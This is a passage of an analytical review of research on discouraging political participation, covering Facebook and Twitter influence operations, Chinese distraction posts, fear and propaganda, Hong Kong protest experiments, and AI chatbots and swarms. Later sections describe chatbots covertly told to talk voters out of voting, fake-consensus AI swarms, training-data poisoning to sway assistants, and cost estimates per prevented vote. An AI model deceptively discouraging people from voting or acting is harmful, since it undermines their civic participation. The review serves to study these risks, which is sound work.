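This result is less precise than the paper's units suggest. The paper reports that seeing Facebook's political advertisements changed verified turnout by −0.009 "percentage points", with a confidence interval from −0.032 to 0.013. The sample is far too small to measure turnout that finely. The figures make sense only as proportions, so the estimate is −0.9 percentage points and the interval runs from −3.2 to +1.3. That interval includes the estimate from 2016, a fall of 1.86 points.

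Most of the advertisements were also poorly suited to testing whether advertising can discourage voting. Among the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade, and most went to supporters of the candidate they promoted. Few people can have seen many advertisements telling them not to vote. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary political advertising on Facebook doesn't discourage voting on a large scale, but it can't rule out that boycott messages do.

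### Russian posts on Twitter

Eady and colleagues looked for effects of the Russian agency's Twitter accounts by surveying 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and examining which posts had appeared in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's posts and changes in political attitudes or voting.

One of their measures is relevant to demobilization. It compared the number of people who had preferred Clinton in the spring and then voted for Trump, voted for a third party or did not vote with the number who had moved away from Trump in the same ways. Exposure to the agency's posts was associated with a shift of 0.4 points in Clinton's favour, too small to distinguish from zero. But this measure combines abstaining with switching, so the other changes could hide a small rise in abstentions.

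The agency's Twitter posts also mostly reached the wrong people for demobilizing Clinton's supporters. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency and 106 from national news organizations. A null result in this group is not very surprising, and it does not show whether advertisements designed for Black Facebook users affected those who saw them.

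Bail and colleagues had earlier also found little sign that interacting with the agency's accounts changed people's attitudes. Eady and colleagues point out that those data came from a single month a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

Kim and colleagues respond that the Twitter studies examined posts rather than targeted advertisements, that following an account does not prove that someone saw a particular message, and that surveys measure turnout poorly. These are reasonable criticisms of the null results, but they don't strengthen the positive result, since the Twitter studies could have missed an effect even if the 2016 estimate is too high.

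### How a small average could hide a large effect

An average effect near zero is compatible with a large effect on a few people. If suppression advertisements lowered turnout by 17.3 points among 11% of the people who saw them and had no effect on the rest, the average fall would be 1.9 points. If the same advertisements also encouraged some recipients to vote, perhaps because the message annoyed them, the average effect could be zero. Small opposing effects may have offset each other in this way in the Acronym experiment, where the estimates for Biden leaners and Trump leaners had opposite signs.

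About 12% of the participants in the Acronym experiment were Black, so a fall of 15 points in their turnout would have lowered average turnout by about 1.8 points, which an experiment that large would have detected. Aggarwal and colleagues found only small differences by race, none of them statistically significant. So heavy political advertising does not normally change Black voters' turnout drastically. The large estimates from 2016 can be right only if the suppression advertisements were different, either because they told people outright not to vote or because they appeared to come from other Black Americans.

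That claim is plausible but has not yet been tested. On present evidence, these advertisements probably had little or no effect on most people who saw them, and perhaps lowered turnout by a few points in some targeted groups. The estimates of 15 points and more are probably too high.

Facebook's records might allow a much better test without researchers having to send discouraging messages. An automatic auction decides which advertisement fills each space in a person's feed, so a boycott advertisement can narrowly lose to an unrelated one. Researchers could compare people who saw the boycott advertisement with people for whom it narrowly lost. Both groups would have been equally attractive to the advertiser, so any difference in their verified turnout would be much easier to attribute to the advertisement. Researchers would need to exclude people who saw it on another occasion.

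The largest claimed effects would be the easiest to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in turnout from 50% to 35%, researchers would need only about 170 people in each group. They would need about 1,600 per group to detect a five-point fall, and about 10,000 to detect the average gap of 1.86 points. They should also analyse the four kinds of advertisement separately and name the groups they expect to be affected before looking at the turnout data. If the advertisements discouraged people from voting, the calls to boycott should lower turnout more than the third-party advertisements do. If turnout is equally lower with both kinds, it is more likely that advertisers picked people who were already becoming less inclined to vote.

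## Distraction, fear and fatigue used against protest

A government that wants to prevent a protest has more options than the 2016 advertisers, who could only give American voters reasons to stay at home. It can fill public conversation with other topics, frighten people, or defeat them so often that they stop trying. Powerful people used these methods long before the internet, and the best recent evidence on them comes from China, Hong Kong and Zimbabwe.

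### Changing the subject

For years, Chinese officials have posted comments online while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call them the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents a post. Most observers assumed that they were there to argue with the government's critics. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from these emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. Government offices had supplied more than 99% of the posts, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid 50 cents a post.

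The researchers read a random 200 of the posts and found none that argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. Across the whole set, they estimated that about 80% were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. By contrast, 65% of posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party were arguments or taunts, so the public seems to have suspected the wrong people.

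The fabricated posts came in bursts, often around events that could bring crowds onto the streets. On the day of riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about them at 5.30 pm. By 8 pm it had told the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts on other subjects, such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from anything that might lead to collective action, while leaving ordinary criticism of officials alone.

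The inference about motive is reasonable but not certain. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at Qingming, a festival for honouring the dead. Officials worry about protests then, but a propaganda office would write tributes to dead heroes for such a holiday anyway. King and colleagues accept that some posts may be routine work by unmotivated staff, though they think the timing of the bursts counts against this as a general explanation.

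The researchers extrapolated from this one district to estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. The emails contained 30,215 posts from a single year. Of the 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for this work, 202 appeared in the emails, so the researchers multiplied 30,215 by 1,031/202 to get about 154,000 posts, or 0.53 per internet user in the district. They applied this rate to the province and scaled the provincial total up to the whole country.

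In the last step, the rate rises from 0.53 to 0.73 posts per user because the calculation switches from about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi to 14.7 million. Keeping the rate at 0.53 would give about 328 million posts. The higher total is right if people in Zhanggong, like those in the rest of the province, were online less than national averages imply. Both totals assume that Zhanggong is typical. The researchers found similar content from the same kind of accounts in a sample of 100 other counties, which supports their description of what the posts were about more than their estimate of how many there were.

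Nobody knows how well the distraction works, since King and colleagues could not measure its effect. About 212 million of the estimated 448 million posts went to commercial sites, where they made up about one in 380 of the some 80 billion posts a year. The paper's figure of one in 178 also counts the posts on government sites. Such a small share could distract many people only if officials concentrated the posts in the right places at the right time, as they seem to have tried to do.

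### Fear

Fear can keep people who oppose a government from protesting. For *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lauren Young recruited 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe and randomly assigned some to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and the others to a neutral one. She found that fear substantially reduced dissent, both in answers to hypothetical questions and in measures of behaviour. It also made people less willing to take risks and more pessimistic about the factors they would weigh in deciding whether to dissent.

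In terms of the calculus of voting, a frightened person adds a possible beating to the cost of acting. They may also lower their estimate of the chance of success, even though they have learned nothing new about it. This makes fear harder to correct than a false belief about danger, because accurate information about the risk may not calm a frightened person.

Young's experiment isolated fear, but real repression also makes people angry. LeBas, in *Repression and dissent in moments of uncertainty*, surveyed the same Zimbabweans repeatedly in the months around the 2018 election, when there were both protests and a crackdown. People exposed to repression became more willing to dissent, as did people who saw others dissenting. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on behaviour, because the repression was not randomly assigned and the surveys measured intentions rather than action. The two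 findings are compatible if fear discourages dissent and anger encourages it. A vague rumour of trouble could then discourage people more than open violence does, because it may not give them anyone to be angry with, though neither study tested this.

### Propaganda that convinces few people

Much official propaganda is so crude that its audience laughs at it. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Huang argues that governments often use such propaganda to display strength rather than to persuade. A government that can make everyone sit through unconvincing messages shows that it is strong enough to impose them, and people who think the government is strong will hesitate to challenge it.

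Huang studied Chinese university students, who have to take courses in political education. Students with more exposure to the material were more likely to believe that the government could maintain control and less willing to take part in dissent, but they were no more satisfied with the political system. A survey like this can't rule out that obedient students both pay attention in class and avoid protests. But if that explained the result, one would expect the students with more exposure to be more satisfied with the system too, and they weren't.

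Huang (2018) found in an experiment that crude propaganda worsened people's opinion of the regime but still made them less willing to protest.

Intimidation requires people to know who is behind the message. King and colleagues considered whether the fabricated posts might be a show of strength and thought it unlikely, because readers did not know the government had written them. A government that wants to distract people, however, has to hide its role.

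Some propaganda does change minds. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports experiments in which emotional nationalist videos increased anti-foreign feeling, an effect still present about a week later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War. So a state can discourage protest against itself while encouraging action against a foreign target.

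It is also unclear how long a show of strength would keep working in a crisis. *Twisted tongue* notes that most research on authoritarian propaganda comes from "normal" times. Compulsory slogans are weaker evidence that a government is in control when it is visibly struggling, which is also when it most needs people to stay at home.

### What people expect others to do

Propaganda might also deter people who don't believe it if they assume that everyone else does. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) lists this "presumed influence" among the mechanisms that researchers have studied. A citizen who thinks her neighbours are loyal will expect to protest almost alone. This discourages her only if she is less willing to protest when she expects fewer people to join her, as many recent theories of protest assume everyone is. A larger crowd is more likely to win, and each person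 in it is less likely to be arrested.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested the assumption in Hong Kong, where democrats marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to Chinese rule. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought were planning to. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all 1,234 whether they had gone.

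Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of how many others would march, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs. The table shows how many students then marched, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Earlier guess | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | −2.1 |
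| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | +6.4 |

Learning that more people planned to march than they had expected made students less likely to go, and learning that fewer did made them more likely to. Overall, 3.1% of the students who were told the planned turnout marched, compared with 2.7% of those who weren't, so the averages alone would not have shown these opposite effects.

Only 37 students marched, so the percentages are based on very few people. The fall among those who had guessed too low is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result is more believable because two separate groups moved in the directions that a single explanation predicts. Attendance is self-reported, but the students faced no legal trouble for marching, and many openly told the researchers that they supported independence for Hong Kong, a far more extreme position.

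Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why a student might prefer to join a smaller march. If enough other people are going, the march may achieve its aim without her. The students also believed that a violent crackdown was more likely at a larger march. Finally, marching with few others better shows her friends how committed she is. The evidence for each reason is only suggestive.

The first reason is easiest to see in the earlier example of a strike that needs 60 of a firm's 100 workers. A worker who expects 20 others to walk out has little reason to join, since the strike will fail anyway. One who expects 59 others has a very strong reason, because the strike will fail without them. One who expects 90 others can stay at work and still get the pay rise. News that support is lower than expected would discourage a worker who thought the strike had barely enough support, but it could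 lead one who thought it would succeed without them to join.

A claim that few people will take part therefore does not always discourage people. Its effect depends on what the audience believed before and how many participants the action needs. A claim that plenty of people are already going can also keep some at home. This makes the earlier evidence from Colorado harder to generalise. Postcards there that reported the low turnout of young Latinos seem to have reduced voting, but they described a group's past habits rather than its plans for a particular event. They may have affected people's sense of what was normal more than their sense of being needed.

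Cantoni and colleagues do not claim that the Hong Kong result holds everywhere. The march was an annual event in a long movement, in a city that tolerated peaceful protest. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, they expect people to be more willing to join when they think others will. Where any protest is illegal, a crackdown is almost certain whatever the turnout, so a bigger crowd mainly lowers each person's risk.

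### When long defeat looks like consent

Missing one protest may also make people less likely to attend the next. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used payments to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one march. The students who went because of the payments were more likely to attend another march a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. If taking part builds a habit, keeping people away could prevent the habit from forming, but the experiment only tested encouraging people to attend.

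John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) studies a poor Appalachian mining valley where a British-owned company controlled much of the land. For generations, the residents had many grievances but seldom voiced them. Gaventa argued that a long series of defeats had taught them not to try, whereas some political scientists of the time would have taken their silence as contentment or indifference. Each failed challenge made the next one less likely, until the company rarely had to defend its position and some residents no longer thought their situation could change.

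Part of this resembles learned helplessness, but fatigue can also silence people. A tired campaigner may still believe that the next petition could succeed but have no free evenings left to work on it, while her opponents can keep going because they have paid staff.

An outsider can't easily tell resignation from consent, which is a problem for Gaventa's argument. Some residents may have valued the company's jobs more than they resented its power. An observer who treats every silence as suppressed anger has a theory that no evidence could contradict, and claims to know what people want better than they do.

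To judge whether silence meant consent, Gaventa looked at what people did when the powerful lost some of their power, and compared communities that had similar grievances but were controlled to different degrees. If people start to complain as soon as it is safe, their earlier silence probably wasn't consent. This test is good but not conclusive, because the organisers who arrive at such moments may also change what people want.

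Surveys can help reveal views that people hide out of fear. Cantoni and colleagues used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of the sample sees an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference in the average count shows what share of people agree with it without exposing any of them. When asked directly, 22% of the students supported using violence to win political rights. The list experiment gave a figure about 17 points higher. The two methods gave similar answers on independence, so the students do not seem to have been hiding their views on that. But the method cannot detect the kind of resignation Gaventa described, because people who have stopped wanting something will not say they support it, even anonymously.

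### Elections, workplaces and complaints

Distraction does not require the power to punish people, so in principle it could work in a democracy as well as in China. Networks of fake accounts run by AI could do it without hundreds of officials. It would probably have little effect on a national election, which everyone hears about for months. It should work better where few people are watching for the chance to act, as with a consultation on a local factory or a complaint with a legal deadline.

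Fatigue transfers to consumer complaints more easily than distraction or fear. A company usually can't punish a customer who wants $40 back, but it can ask for the same receipt three times. Most people will eventually give up, without the company having to persuade them that their claim is wrong. If the company also warns them that claims take months, the warning may be true because the company itself causes the delay.

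People's expectations of what others will do matter whenever an action needs many participants, as with strikes, union votes and complaints to a regulator that acts only when many people report the same problem. They matter much less to a customer seeking a refund, who can succeed alone.

Fear and shows of strength depend much more on the power to punish. An employer can dismiss people or cut their hours, though it can't jail them, and in some places it can require staff to attend a meeting against a union. By Huang's reasoning, such a meeting could deter workers who don't believe what they hear there, although all of Huang's evidence comes from a one-party state. A political party in a country with a secret ballot and independent courts has far less to threaten voters with, and an anonymous advertiser like the Internet Research Agency can't display its own strength. Such an advertiser can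 still remind people of a danger from someone else, which is likely to work best on people who have already experienced violence at a polling station or a picket line.

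## What AI adds and what experiments with chatbots show

The officials in Zhanggong had to write thousands of posts, and the advertisers of 2016 could only guess from people's interests what might keep them from voting. AI can do most of the writing and reduce some of the guesswork. It also lets a sender hold a conversation with each person, which used to require sending canvassers door to door. Two large sets of experiments have measured how such conversations affect people's willingness to act, and in one of them the researchers told a chatbot to discourage real voters.

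### Cheap variety and tailored doubts

A campaign that could once afford three radio spots can now have a language model write a different message for every voter on its list. Varying the message probably matters more for discouraging people from voting than for winning them over, because people vote for different reasons and a message that attacks the wrong reason is wasted. A warning about long queues, for example, won't deter someone who votes by post.

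The measured benefits of tailoring are smaller than this reasoning suggests. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic AI-written message with messages customized to the reader and with interactive ones that got people to think the issue through. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. An experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found a modest benefit from matching messages to people's ideology. A participant one standard deviation more liberal than another was willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used the liberal version of a message.

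In a conversation, a chatbot can use what a person tells it instead of relying on guesses about them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports chatbot experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants first wrote about an issue that mattered to them, and the chatbot usually received what they wrote, along with their preferred candidate and how likely they were to vote. In one version of the Polish experiment, the chatbot made general arguments without using this information, and it changed people's candidate preferences about as much.

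The Polish results on voting likelihood were less consistent. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, a chatbot that urged them to vote raised their voting likelihood by 4.4 points, but the effect disappeared when the chatbot stopped personalising. Among supporters of his rival, Karol Nawrocki, a chatbot given almost no instructions on how to persuade did better than the carefully instructed one. So it is still unclear whether knowing people's reasons helps to get them to vote, let alone to keep them at home.

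### Crowds that don't exist

AI can also imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same thing at the same time, which is how detectors caught them. A swarm can give each account its own slang, habits and posting hours.

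Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so if forty apparently unconnected neighbours say they aren't bothering to vote in the council election, staying at home starts to look normal.

The Colorado postcards suggest that this could work, but the Hong Kong march suggests that it could backfire. Someone running a swarm would therefore have to know which kind of audience they had.

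A swarm could also reduce participation without mentioning it. Schroeder and colleagues describe coordinated harassment that drives politicians, journalists and activists out of public life. They also describe a flood of artificial posts that leaves ordinary users unsure who is real, so that they stop posting or move to private groups. They point out that platforms earn money from active users, which would give them a reason to intervene before too many left. However, that incentive is to keep people using the platform, which they can do without voting.

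Their boldest suggestion is that AI agents could run thousands of experiments an hour, using people's reactions to work out who intends to vote and which tactics succeed. This is doubtful for elections. The agents can see likes and replies but not ballots, and official voting records appear only after the election. Even with those records, detecting an effect of one or two percentage points would take thousands of people. The agents would have to optimise something else, such as how many people reply that they have given up on politics, and that may have little to do with who votes. The method suits online petitions and public consultations better, because their organisers often publish a running count.

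Few cases of AI being used to keep people from acting are well documented. The best known is the robocall before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, which used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes from the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but on voter suppression they describe only what swarms could do. They are arguing that the danger is real, so they would presumably have cited a good case if they had known of one.

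The shortage of cases is only mildly reassuring. An AI-written post in the voice of someone sick of politics looks just like a real one, and a private conversation leaves no public trace. AI companies report the misuse they detect on their own services, but they can't see what people do with freely available models on their own computers.

### Chatbots told to discourage voters

The American experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. In the months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 people spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot. It argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random. It also had a second goal that depended on the person. If they already supported its candidate, it tried to make them more likely to vote.

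The published prompts instructed the chatbot to make the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. This matters for interpreting the results, because a chatbot without that instruction would be expected to have no effect on their turnout. The prompts suggested three arguments: that voting takes effort while one vote changes nothing, that abstaining can be a principled protest, and that people who are torn or poorly informed may act more responsibly by not voting. In terms of the calculus of voting, these arguments make voting seem like more effort and less likely to decide the result, and they turn the sense of duty against voting.

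Voting likelihood rose by 2.6 points out of 100 among Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris one. Among the people the chatbot tried to discourage, voting likelihood rose by 0.4 points for Harris supporters and 0.2 points for Trump supporters, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence intervals include a fall of about 0.7 points at most.

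The chatbot's arguments for abstaining may have had an effect, even though the more than a thousand people who heard them did not seem to be put off voting. The experiment measured changes from before the conversation to after it, and had no group that talked with a chatbot about something neutral. Talking for eight minutes about an issue they care about might make most people keener to vote. If so, the arguments for abstaining may have cancelled out that increase.

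The results for the most committed voters hint at this. At least half of the participants had put their likelihood of voting at 100 before the conversation. In this group, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot ended 0.8 points lower than those who talked with the pro-Trump one, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended 0.5 points lower than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. Nobody can go above 100, so the people who heard arguments for abstaining must have fallen by at least these amounts on average. The average for everyone who heard those arguments rose slightly, so those who had started below 100 must have become a little more inclined to vote.

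This is weak evidence of discouragement. Lin and colleagues made the split after seeing the data. The chatbot also praised the rival candidate, which could dampen a supporter's enthusiasm without any mention of abstaining. Some people who first answer 100 will also give a lower number when asked again, and encouragement may have kept more of them at 100. In Canada, the answers of committed Mark Carney supporters fell by 1.2 points even after a chatbot urged them to vote.

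In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the researchers dropped the discouraging instruction, so the rival candidate's chatbot was not supposed to change people's likelihood of voting. The table shows how much higher that likelihood was among people who talked with their own candidate's chatbot, which encouraged them to vote, than among people who talked with the rival's.

| Supporters of | Rival's chatbot tried to | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval |
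|---|---|---|---|
| Trump (US) | discourage voting | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Harris (US) | discourage voting | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Carney (Canada) | leave voting unchanged | 0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | leave voting unchanged | 1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | leave voting unchanged | 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | leave voting unchanged | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

The American differences don't stand out from the others, as they should if the discouraging instruction had been very effective. The four estimates from Canada and Poland average about 1.1 points, half the American figure, but they are too imprecise to show whether the instruction lowered voting likelihood by a point or two or did nothing.

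Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, pointed out in the *Peer Review File* (2025) that the chatbot was promoting a candidate to people while also urging them not to vote. If it had won a Harris supporter over to Trump and then persuaded them to stay at home, Trump would have lost that vote. Lin and colleagues replied that they had expected the combination to be as effective as possible, but that it may have sent a mixed message, which is why they dropped it in the later experiments.

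One published sample conversation shows how little discouragement a person might hear. The chatbot tells a voter worried about the Supreme Court that it will explain why their vote might not matter much, but the rest of the message is about Trump's judicial appointments. A chatbot whose only goal was to discourage the voter would presumably have done so more effectively.

The participants did not know what the chatbot was trying to do. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers introduced it as "neutral and non-judgemental" and explained its instructions afterwards. In this respect, the experiment resembles covert persuasion more than an open campaign chatbot. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the research differs from the supplement, stating that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

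Lin and colleagues also went further than the researchers behind the earlier turnout experiments were willing to go, by having a chatbot try to talk people out of voting shortly before a real election. To limit the harm, they told participants before election day what the chatbot had been doing and reminded them that voting is a right and a responsibility. As a result, the experiment could not measure the chatbot's effect on turnout. When the researchers contacted people again more than a month later, about two-fifths of each person's change in voting likelihood seemed to remain, but the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in a direct comparison of the groups.

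The public data may allow a more direct measure of discouragement than a 100-point scale on which most people start at the top. Before and after the conversation, participants also said what they would do if the election were held that day, and the options included not voting out of protest and not voting despite being able to. Researchers could count how many people moved to those answers after talking with each chatbot.

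### Getting people to sign

Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did and included a neutral comparison, which the American election experiment lacked. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in total. About a fifth talked with an AI about an uncontroversial subject such as recycling. The rest talked with an AI that tried, without saying so, to get them to sign one of eight petitions, on causes ranging from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

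The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and different persuasion strategies. The effects on more demanding actions were smaller. People gave about eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation. When they could raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, they made 2.3 more clicks, but this increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Voting takes far more effort than signing a petition, so extrapolating a 20-point effect to turnout would be very optimistic.

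In both experiments, larger changes in attitudes did not go with larger increases in signing, perhaps because information changes minds but does less to get people to act. In the first experiment, the versions from which people felt they had learned most also changed attitudes most (a correlation of 0.87), but how much people felt they had learned was unrelated to signing (−0.15). In the second, presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI choose among all the techniques raised signing most, by 23.7 points. Since even the worst strategy worked well, which technique the AI uses seems to matter less than having the conversation at all.

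### Would it work in reverse?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations that urged people to act. Their chatbot raised signing by 20 points, but this doesn't establish that reversing its instructions would lower signing by as much. In the threshold model, if 30% of people would sign a petition without persuasion, raising this to about 50% takes a push of roughly half a standard deviation in people's willingness to sign. The same push downwards would cut signing to 15%, and in a group where 90% of people vote, it would cut turnout to 78%. Lin and colleagues saw no drop close to that size in people's stated likelihood of voting.

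One reason to expect a weaker effect when a chatbot discourages action is that much of the rise in signing may have come from raising the subject and asking. A woman who is angry about child poverty but has never heard of the petition may sign it as soon as someone shows it to her. Discouraging her would not have reduced signing, because she wasn't going to sign anyway. A chatbot that tries to discourage voting has a further problem, because it also reminds people that there is an election.

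The most successful single techniques fit this explanation. One was to have people plan when, where and how they would sign, and another was to lead them through a series of small commitments. Both help people do something they already half intend to do, and neither has an obvious counterpart for discouraging action. A discouraging chatbot could try to disrupt a plan only if the person already had one.

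Another technique was nearly the opposite of a futility message. The AI gave people evidence that individual actions like theirs lead to measurable results. This raised signing by between 16 and 21 points, less than planning or commitment did. If doubt that signing would achieve anything had been the main obstacle, this technique should have had an unusually large effect. The result suggests that a message saying a petition is useless would not be especially powerful either, though people may worry more about futility when an action takes an afternoon than when it takes a minute.

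There are also reasons why discouraging people might be easier. Someone whom a chatbot persuades to act still has to find the website and fill in the form, and can give up at any point, while someone who decides not to act has nothing left to do. Signing also rose mostly among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that many supporters are only loosely committed to acting on it, and such people might be as easy to discourage as to encourage. If the action has a deadline, a chatbot could make people miss it without arguing against acting, just by suggesting that they think it over until next week.

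A chatbot could probably discourage some people from signing a petition, but less effectively than it can encourage them to sign, and it would probably have even less effect on people who vote out of habit or duty. Researchers could easily check the guess about petitions by running the same experiment with a chatbot that argues against signing. Afterwards, they could explain what they had done and offer the petition again, so that anyone who had been discouraged could still sign, whereas someone discouraged from voting can't vote once the election is over.

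### Who would talk to it?

Even if these results are correct, they may not matter much in practice, because the participants were paid to have the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all, and one of them, Ben Tappin, argues in a separate paper that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion. Lin and colleagues write in the *Peer Review File* that it is a major challenge to get voters to choose to talk with a chatbot, particularly voters who support the other side.

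Reaching people is even harder for a campaign that wants to discourage voting. A campaign trying to raise turnout can talk to its own supporters, who may be glad to hear from it, but one trying to lower turnout has to reach its opponent's supporters. Few Harris supporters would open a chat with the Trump campaign to hear why they shouldn't vote. The campaign would also need many conversations. If a chatbot lowered turnout by two percentage points among everyone it talked with, it would have to talk with 500,000 of the opponent's supporters to prevent 10,000 votes.

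But a sender could buy that attention, as the researchers did. They paid about £12 an hour, so a seven-minute conversation costs £1.40 and half a million of them cost £700,000, or £70 for each vote prevented. This is far below the roughly $900 for each abstention implied by the most favourable reading of Acronym's advertising experiment in 2020. The comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes a two-point effect that the American experiment does not support. Paying half a million people to chat about an election would also be hard to hide. Still, these figures suggest that cost alone would not stop a rich sender with a chatbot that worked.

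Those who take the risk more seriously reply that chatbots already have an audience, since campaigns can put them on websites and in messaging apps, and many people consult general-purpose assistants every day. Campaign chatbots are a weak example of the risk of discouragement, because they will mostly attract people the campaign wants to vote. The argument is stronger for general-purpose assistants. Someone who asks one whether it is worth voting in a safe seat has started the conversation, is probably undecided, and may trust the answer more than an advertisement. They may also return to the subject over weeks or months, whereas the experiments tested only single conversations of under ten minutes.

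To exploit this, a sender would have to influence what the assistant tells people. The company that runs it could do so directly, while an outsider might try to do so through the model's training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train their models on it. They think such tactics are already in use. Using training data to make an assistant talk people out of voting would be much harder than using it to slip a false claim into the assistant's answers, because the sender can't control when the subject comes up or what else the model has learned about it.

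Swarms of fake accounts don't need people to start a conversation, because they can reply to anyone who posts in public. But a few replies from strangers involve much less contact than a seven-minute conversation, and the experiments provide little evidence about their effects. At present a hostile sender can have brief contact with many people or long conversations with a few, and the large effects on behaviour come from the long conversations.

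The sceptics are therefore probably right to doubt that outsiders could use conversation to discourage a large electorate from voting. Their argument is weaker for small contests, where a few hundred people can decide the result, and for assistants that people already consult. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots changed candidate preferences more among people who trusted AI and less among those who were heavily involved in politics. If discouragement follows the same pattern, it would work best on people who pay little attention to politics and ask an assistant at election time. Many of them are already close to not voting.

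## Whether tests of AI persuasion would detect inaction

A company could release a model that is good at talking people out of voting without knowing it. Most tests of AI persuasion check whether a model can change someone's opinion. A few also check whether it can get someone to act, but in nearly all of these, researchers tell the model to encourage the action. The main exception is the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a chatbot tried to keep the rival candidate's supporters from voting.

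### Tests that measure opinion

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Participants then rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, talking with a chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate.

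In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so some people heard arguments for a policy and others heard arguments against it. This tested whether chatbots could change opinions in either direction, but not whether they could discourage people from acting. A woman who turns against a higher minimum wage can still vote on it, and the five-point scale would register her change of opinion. But another woman may still support the increase and decide that nothing she does will bring it about, which the scale would miss. For their main results, the researchers also reduced the scale to support or no support, so a supporter who stopped caring would be counted the same way as one who had come to oppose the policy.

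Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The strategy most strongly associated with a change of opinion was urging people to act, for example by phoning a representative or signing a petition. The chatbots had only been asked to change opinions, and nobody recorded whether participants acted. The link may also run the other way, if chatbots suggest action once someone already agrees. Discouraging people from acting was not among the ten strategies. The list came from the conversations, so the chatbots probably didn't do it often. But the search was for strategies that might explain changes of opinion, so it could have missed one that affected only action.

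*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of lay people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the first three of its four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

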